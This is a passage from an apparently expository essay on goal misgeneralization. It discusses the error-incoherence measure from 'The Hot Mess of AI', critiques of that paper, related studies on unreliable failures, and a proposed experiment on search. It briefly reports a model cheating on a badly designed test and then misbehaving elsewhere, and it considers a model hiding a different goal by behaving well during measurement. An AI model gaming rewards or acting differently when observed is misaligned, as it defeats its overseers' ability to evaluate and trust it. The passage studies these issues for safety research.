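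The cheating wasn't goal misgeneralization, because it earned a high reward from a badly designed test. Only the misbehaviour in other settings was unexpected. When the training instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. Again, two models could do equally well by the training reward and behave very differently outside training, and the context in which a model learned a behaviour was more informative than its score.

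### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The CoinRun agent fails in a predictable way, by going right. Other systems fail differently each time they attempt the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure is more common in language models, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from their own average. The researchers then calculated what they call error-incoherence:

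error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a question has two options. We write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and measure error by squared distance. A model that is right 80% of the time has an average answer of (0.8, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A wrong answer has an error of 2, so the model's average error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which leaves 0.32 for the variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. A model that always chooses the wrong option has an error-incoherence of 0.

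For one question with two options, this version of the measure equals the proportion of right answers, as long as the model sometimes gets it wrong. A model that improves from 50% to 80% therefore also becomes more "incoherent", so a high score needn't mean that a model is confused. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms, but found similar trends with squared distances. They also combined many questions, most with more than two options, so their scores don't just restate accuracy.

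In the corridor with the coin on the left, an agent that always goes right has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that moves at random has 0.5. The measure can distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one behaving aimlessly, but only after someone has moved the coin.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all well behind today's strongest models. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

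Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer and on software tasks where they took more actions. Those tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also split the attempts at each task into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally successful, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

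*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, so long attempts would end in a wider variety of answers no matter who was reasoning. The comparison between the two halves doesn't rule this out. Length still helps predict which errors will vary, but we can't conclude that longer reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

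Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. In a small survey, people judged more intelligent animals, AI models and organizations to be less coherent, but their judgments don't show how any of these systems work.

Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, and bias hardly changed. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impossible when an AI acts in the world, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next.

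*Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which covers repeated attempts at the same tasks by 11 families of frontier models, supports the view that many failures are due to unreliability. Successful runs of a task tended to follow a similar path of tool use. When a model succeeded only sometimes, how closely it followed that path varied a lot, and it tended to drift away gradually instead of making one decisive early mistake. When a model always failed, its path varied less.

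But the two papers interpret consistent failure differently. *Capable but Unreliable* treats it as a sign that the model lacks the ability, while Hägele and colleagues associate it with pursuing the wrong goal. Both are possible, and we can't tell from the consistency of the errors which is correct. We would have to show separately that the model can do the task, as Everitt and colleagues did with their block-building tests.

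### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a network learns the right objective before it becomes a reliable optimizer. They wrote a program that moves a point towards the minimum of a four-dimensional quadratic function in small steps of fixed length. They trained transformers to predict the next step from the point's current position. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each.

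In the test, each model started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps, using its own predictions to choose each one. Larger models followed the original program for longer and finished closer to the minimum. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that larger models learn the right target faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The paper compares this to training a mesa-optimizer, but the network doesn't have to search to do the task. The direction of steepest descent follows from a formula, so a network can map each position to a step without comparing alternatives. Under Flint's definition, the network and the point it moves could still be an optimizing system, since the point approaches the same small target from many starting positions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about controllers than about networks that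 search.

The variance here also has a different meaning, because it comes from differences between starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same task. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a given starting point always led to the same finish. In Flint's terms, the larger models shrank the region where points ended up more slowly than they moved its centre towards the minimum.

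### Would more capable systems fail at random?

Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that error-incoherence describes only the composition of a model's errors, so an almost perfect model could score high if its few errors were inconsistent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score low. RobertM also noted that the small transformers in the optimizer experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about capable systems that pursue a different goal.

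One of the researchers replied that, among imperfect systems, high variance and low bias would still be preferable, because a model that went wrong would be less likely to pursue the same unintended goal across many copies or over a long period. The researchers agreed that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post had overstated the implications. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the results as "a piece of evidence" and call the effect of model size inconsistent.

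A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* defended the connection with goal misgeneralization. If a system's capabilities generalize better than its goal, as in CoinRun, we should expect consistent failures. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against goal misgeneralization, though the commenter thought the evidence extremely weak. Another commenter pointed out that skilled behaviour can vary too. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so different moves in different games needn't be mistakes.

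I think a more serious limitation is that the main experiments didn't include a shift designed to separate two goals. In its training levels, a CoinRun agent fails only when it gets stuck or runs into a monster or lava. These accidents could easily differ between attempts, so its errors there could be mostly variance. When the coin is moved, most of the errors have the same cause. If the intended goal and the proxy lead to the same answers on a benchmark, we can't use that benchmark to determine how consistent a model's errors will be when the two lead to different answers.

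The argument also depends on whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. One of the researchers said that a model secretly pursuing another goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. But RobertM pointed out elsewhere in the discussion that such a model might behave well during measurement. Its few errors in the test could then be random, and its consistent errors would come later.

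### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares how well outcome measures and the search definition forecast behaviour. The CoinRun experiments include a clear shift between two goals but no test for search. The studies of Sokoban networks provide some of the best evidence of search, but they were designed to find planning, not to forecast which of two goals a network would follow after a shift. Arghal and colleagues used behavioural tests and probes on the same language model, but the behavioural tests were what revealed its tendency to move towards useless keys.

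Hubinger's claim that robust capability depends on search is therefore still untested in the best-known cases of goal misgeneralization. To test it, researchers would need agents that behave alike in training, some of which search and some of which don't. They would record each measure's predictions, then move the coin to see which goal the agents pursued and add walls to see whether they stayed capable. Both changes are needed because an agent that heads for the wrong end of an open corridor may not be able to get round a wall.

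The reflex agents would be the hardest to identify. Training the same network from many random starting points might produce both reflex agents and agents that search, but researchers would still have to show that some of them don't search.
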